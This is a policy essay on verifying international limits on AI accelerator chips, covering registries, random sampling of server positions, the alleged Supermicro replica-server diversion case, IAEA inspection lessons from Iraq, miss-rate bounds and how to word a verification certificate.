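These tools may still serve export enforcement well. Feldgoise describes their purpose as generating leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive, and a tool that finds one smuggled chip in ten can do both. For a claim of absence, however, the other nine would still count against the limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining timing checks with a central chip registry, which would at least show regulators how many chips they had failed to locate.

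### Is chip tracking a technical or a political problem?

In 2026, a critic pointed out that a draft verification system for rival states would miss data centers that a government secretly helped its companies build. The critic said that the minimum requirement was chip tracking trusted by both sides. The designer saw tracking as an upstream problem and expected the solutions to be more political than technological.

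The critic is right about what a claim of absence requires. Parts of the tracking problem are also clearly technical, including copied keys, coarse location estimates and the difficulty of proving that a chip reported dead no longer works.

The designer can reasonably leave the premises about manufacturing to negotiators, because no chip feature can make a government disclose an undeclared factory or let foreign inspectors into its declared ones. It is also reasonable to work on monitoring declared clusters in the meantime, since an agreement would need that monitoring even if chip tracking were perfect.

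The political part is so important because collusion can hide chips from the verifier. Suppose a government's factories make 1,000,000 chips but register only 990,000. Every registered chip then answers from its declared location, and the limit for each site equals its declared number. The 10,000 unregistered chips cause no missing or late replies, so the verifier would find no discrepancy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would rely mainly on several years of sales records from chipmakers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from server companies such as Dell and Lenovo. These records are more convincing when the buyer and seller are in different countries and neither government controls both sets of records. If one government controls the factory, the customs office and the cloud company, comparing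 their records may show only that the government made them match. Imports of lithography equipment are harder to conceal because the foreign seller has its own records of how many machines it delivered.

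## Inspecting the site and stating the remaining doubt

A sealed perimeter and trusted sensors both depend on an initial survey that finds every accelerator at the site, but export inspections usually start from a list. Avellar and Grunewald describe a visit in which the company first supplies an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers against those reported to the regulator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have inspectors count chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. These methods suit a regulator worried about missing chips, but to find undeclared chips, inspectors have to sample places instead of devices.

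### Sampling places

Suppose the operator now hides the 400 extra chips among ordinary equipment instead of in a locked hall. The four halls have 1,500 server positions. The operator declares that 1,250 of them hold accelerator servers with eight GPUs each, which accounts for the 10,000 declared chips. It declares that the other 250 hold storage and networking equipment, but 50 of those positions actually hold disguised accelerator servers.

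If inspectors open *r* positions at random out of *M*, and *h* of the *M* positions contain hidden servers, the chance of missing all of them is

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \binom{M-h}{r} \Big/ \binom{M}{r} \approx \left(1 - \frac{h}{M}\right)^r.$$

The table gives the chance of finding at least one hidden server, with columns for smaller hidden groups as well.

| Positions opened | 50 hidden | 5 hidden | 1 hidden |
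|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of the 1,250 declared accelerator servers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 of all 1,500 positions | 96% | 27% | 6% |
| 14 of the 250 other positions | 96% | 25% | 6% |
| All 250 other positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opening all 1,250 declared servers would take the most work and find no hidden ones. Checking 14 of the other 250 positions is as effective as checking 90 across the whole site, because the operator's declaration narrows down where a hidden server could be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the related point that mandatory reports help even when false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove.

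At a site that has already reached its cap, one hidden server would make the claim false, and 14 checks would probably miss it. The inspectors should therefore open all 250. Six inspectors who each open four an hour would need about ten and a half hours.

These figures assume that an inspector who opens a case always recognizes an accelerator. If the disguise fools an inspector one time in five, 14 checks will miss all 50 hidden servers about 8% of the time instead of 4%.

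The declared servers need checking too, because an operator could put ten GPUs in a case that should hold eight. Two extra GPUs in each of 200 servers would add 400 chips. A random sample of 18 of the 1,250 declared servers would include at least one of the 200 about 96% of the time, but the inspectors would have to count the GPUs inside each case.

Nuclear inspectors divide their work in a similar way. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch someone who has taken a lot of material from a few. They then make sensitive measurements of a random sample to catch someone who has taken a little from many.

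None of these checks covers a room that is missing from the floor plan, even if the inspectors open all 1,500 positions. At four servers to a rack, 50 servers need 13 racks, which might fit in a 40-square-meter room. The verifier therefore has to make its own list of places to inspect before it draws a sample.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, requires states to report the layout of their facilities and then checks it. Its inspectors look around, measure lengths and study satellite images. They sometimes use equipment that can detect changes to a room or to underground rooms nearby. They visit during and after construction, and the early visits are useful because finished walls hide what is behind them.

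Inspectors could measure a data center from outside and compare its floor area with the total for the listed rooms and walls. If 40 square meters are unaccounted for, they know how large a space to look for. Their list should also include the loading area, parked vehicles, and the spaces above ceilings and under raised floors.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send servers containing advanced NVIDIA GPUs to China without a license. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and posed as their final user.

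By the time Supermicro's compliance team carried out an audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly gone to China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant and a broker preparing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

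*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes further alleged deceptions, including controlling access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and producing false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

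One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges. The company itself is not a defendant.

The replicas in this case would have concealed a shortage, since the buyer's records listed servers that were no longer there. Attestation is good at exposing this, because a replica has no key and can't answer a challenge. An inspector could pick boxes at random, power up the servers in a room with no outside connection and challenge each one to prove it holds the key that the manufacturer registered. Without the isolated room, somebody could relay the answers from China. Even if only a tenth of the boxes held replicas,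 a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Attestation doesn't expose the 50 disguised servers because they are in addition to the declared hardware. Every declared chip is present and attests correctly. If an inspector asks why a supposed storage server doesn't attest, the operator can reply that it has no accelerator.

Moving labels would hide a surplus just as well, because an operator could put a storage server's label on a working accelerator server. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering on labels, check that equipment works and compare the credentials of the company's representatives with those submitted in advance. An inspector looking for a surplus also has to open the case, because a server that won't switch on may be a replica, or it may contain eight real GPUs with the power disconnected.

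A diverted server is missing from its original site and undeclared at its new one. A verifier who discovered the replicas would know that the real servers were somewhere else, but not where.

### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to a United Nations document on the first inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one aim was to check both. The alleged replica scheme involved an incorrect declaration, while the operator with 50 disguised servers has made an incomplete one.

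Iraq showed how much inspectors can miss when they check only whether a state's declaration is correct. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center twice a year. These were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and they took up little more than a quarter of the site (IAEA Bulletin, 1992).

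When inspectors gained access to the rest of the site in 1991, they found what their leader, Dimitri Perricos, called "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before". The Washington Institute, a think tank, quotes Perricos as saying that Iraq did most of its secret development work there. The earlier inspectors had not necessarily been careless, because their agreement with Iraq covered the declared facilities. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, Perricos recalled that they had gone to only two or three of these, under heavy escort.

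Iraq's new declaration in April 1991 was also incomplete. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it listed only material Iraq had already declared and left out much larger amounts that Iraq had secretly acquired or produced.

At two other sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, the IAEA reported that Iraqi authorities refused to let inspectors in and removed material while they waited. In one of these incidents, according to FAS, inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Inspectors at a data center should therefore watch every exit before they ask to come in. START I, a later treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, allowed inspectors to patrol the perimeter and check departing vehicles during some inspections.

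Governments responded to the discoveries in Iraq by giving the IAEA more power. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement introduced in 1997, a state must also report non-nuclear buildings on nuclear sites, certain research and the manufacture of relevant equipment. The IAEA can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, any other location in the country. In a later review, the IAEA judged that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held this authority in 1991.

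A chip agreement would need a similar right to enter every building on a site, including those that supposedly contain no accelerators. But 24 hours' notice would be too long, because 50 servers fit in one truck. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and test the cloth for particles that remain after the material is removed, but a GPU leaves no comparable trace. Chip inspectors would need to arrive with almost no notice or already have guards at the exits.

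The IAEA's conclusions reflect how much it has been able to check. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For another 61 states, which had also accepted the Additional Protocol, it could say this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. The EU (2026) has since put the number under evaluation at 63. So even with wide powers of access, the agency may need years before it will state that something is absent.

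With attestation reports alone, a verifier can state only that the declared accelerators are configured as the operator says.

### How large a violation should the verifier be able to detect?

No realistic survey is certain to find every GPU, so the verifier has to choose a size of violation that it will detect reliably. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed for one nuclear weapon, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency accepts a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, because higher probabilities require many more measurements. Critics say a weapon could need far less material, in which case the agency could meet its target and still miss a serious violation.

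Suppose the verifier chooses 400 accelerators as the smallest hidden group it promises to detect. If the operator has declared 10,000, the verifier can certify only that the site has fewer than 10,400. To get a certificate for "no more than 10,000", the operator would have to remove 50 servers and declare 9,600 accelerators, so that any violation of the cap would require more than 400 hidden chips. Giving up 4% of the site's capacity is expensive, so the operator has a reason to help the verifier develop more sensitive checks.

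### Adding up the miss rates

Even if the inspectors have opened all 250 positions declared as other equipment and would recognize any accelerator there, chips could still be hidden at the site in four ways. The table gives an illustrative miss rate for each, meaning the chance of missing a group of at least 100 chips.

| Where the chips are or how they enter | Safeguard | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
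| Extra GPUs in declared servers | Inspectors open 80 of the 1,250 at random | 4% |
| A room missing from the floor plan | Inspectors measure the building | 1% |
| Through a sealed door | Inspectors check every seal | 2% |
| Through a door in use | Cameras, other sensors and searches | 3% |

The first two rows describe the survey and have a combined allowance of 5%. Only the first figure comes from a calculation. If each overfilled server contains two extra GPUs, 100 extra GPUs are spread across 50 servers, and a sample of 80 servers misses all 50 about 3.4% of the time, which the table rounds up to 4%.

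The threshold for each row is 100 chips because if an operator split 400 chips among the four routes, at least one route would account for 100 or more.

If the operator had to choose its routes in advance, its chance of success would be at most 4%, the highest figure in the table. But it may learn that a camera is broken or that a seal doesn't fit properly, and then bring chips in that way. The verifier should therefore use the chance that at least one safeguard fails, which can't exceed the sum:

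$$\beta \leq 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.10.$$

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they were, the exact figure would be 9.7%, so avoiding that assumption loosens the bound only slightly.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that all verification tools are imperfect and recommend combinations that make up for each tool's weaknesses. A second tool reduces the risk on a route only if it covers that route. If the seal on a door misses 2% of entries and a camera on the same door misses 10%, the two together miss 0.2%, provided their failures are independent. A camera on a different door would leave the miss rate at this one at 2%.

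The verifier also needs evidence for the miss rates. It could ask a separate team to hide chips or bring them in, and record how often the inspectors fail to notice. If the inspectors caught all of 99 attempts, the verifier could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 3%. The same confidence in a rate below 2% would take 149 attempts without a miss, and a rate below 1% would take 299. The team has to try as hard as a real operator would, or the results will understate the miss rate.

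The chance that a certified site is hiding chips depends on both the miss rate and how suspicious the verifier was beforehand, so a 10% miss rate does not mean a 10% chance of hidden chips. Suppose the miss rate is 10% and the verifier accepts 95% of honest sites. If one site in ten hides at least 400 chips and the rest hide none, about 1.2% of the sites that pass are hiding them. If half of all sites hide chips, the figure is 9.5%. The certificate should therefore state the miss rate and let readers apply their own prior suspicion.

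### Wording the certificate

With these figures, the verifier could write the following:

> From 1 March to 31 May, halls A to D and the loading area of this site together contained fewer than 10,400 processors that meet the attached definition, including disconnected, boxed and faulty ones. The operator declared 10,000. If the site had contained 400 or more undeclared processors at any time in this period, the verifier would have had at most a 10% chance of missing them. The verifier makes no such promise about smaller numbers. The attached test records support the 10% figure, which assumes that (1) inspectors searched every space within the boundary, except for the 1% allowance for an unlisted room; (2) inspectors recognized every accelerator in the cases they opened, and no declared server has room for more than two extra GPUs; (3) guards controlled every opening from before the survey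 began, and inspectors sealed each hall as they finished it; (4) the seals, sensors and searches performed as well as they did in the tests; and (5) no inspector, guard or supplier of monitoring equipment helped the operator hide chips. Attestation reports confirmed the identity and configuration of the declared accelerators that could respond, but the verifier did not use them as evidence that there were no others. This certificate does not cover other sites or connections to them.

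If the verifier can estimate the chance that a premise is false, it should add that chance to the bound. For example, a 5% chance that a guard takes a bribe would raise the bound from 10% to 15%. Some premises will have no credible estimate, and those should stay on the list in words, so that a reader who doubts one knows that the 10% figure no longer holds.

The certificate should be just as clear about gaps. In a 2025 statement on undeclared nuclear work in Iran, the IAEA wrote that it was "not in a position to determine" whether the related material was still outside its supervision. If a fire alarm emptied the guard posts one night, a verifier could use the same wording for that period.

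Sometimes the verifier should issue no certificate. Some states have older agreements with the IAEA that suspend both their duty to provide an initial report on nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a sound conclusion about those states. If an operator won't let inspectors into one of the four halls, the verifier can report the refusal, but it shouldn't use attestation reports from the other three in place of an inspection.

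### Is some chance of detection enough?

One could argue that this is stricter than necessary, because a regime only has to detect enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk. Avellar and Grunewald take this view of export controls, where a check that smugglers can evade is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

This is a good argument for imperfect inspections. Suppose that an operator gains *G* from hidden chips and loses *L* if the verifier rejects its claim. An honest operator also faces some risk of rejection, because of false alarms. What discourages cheating is the difference between the two risks, so cheating doesn't pay if

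$$\big[P_B(R) - P_A(R)\big] \, L > G,$$

where *P<sub>B</sub>*(*R*) is the chance of rejection at a site with hidden chips and *P<sub>A</sub>*(*R*) is the chance at an honest one.

If an inspection has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, an operator who hides hardware is 85 percentage points more likely to be flagged than one who doesn't, and a penalty 1.2 times the gain from hiding it is enough to deter. Even a weak inspection can deter if the penalty is severe. Fourteen random checks among the 250 other positions have only a 5.6% chance of finding a single hidden server. If they cause no false alarms, a penalty more than 18 times the gain would still make the operator lose on average by hiding that server. The verifier couldn't certify that the server was absent, but it might reasonably expect the operator not to take the risk.

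The argument fails if hidden chips can't affect the evidence. When the verifier has only messages from the declared equipment, it is as likely to reject a site without hidden chips as a site with them, so no penalty is large enough to deter an operator from hiding chips. Rejecting more sites at random would punish honest operators as often as dishonest ones. An operator might still hold back because it wrongly believes the verifier can detect silent chips, but it would lose that reason once it understood how the check works.

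Deterrence also depends on whether a penalty follows detection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties for violations. The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations, and governments then decide what to do. If an operator expects them to do nothing, *L* is close to zero and even a very reliable inspection won't deter it. The certificate can still be accurate, because its miss rate is based on what inspectors can find, whether or not the operator fears being caught.
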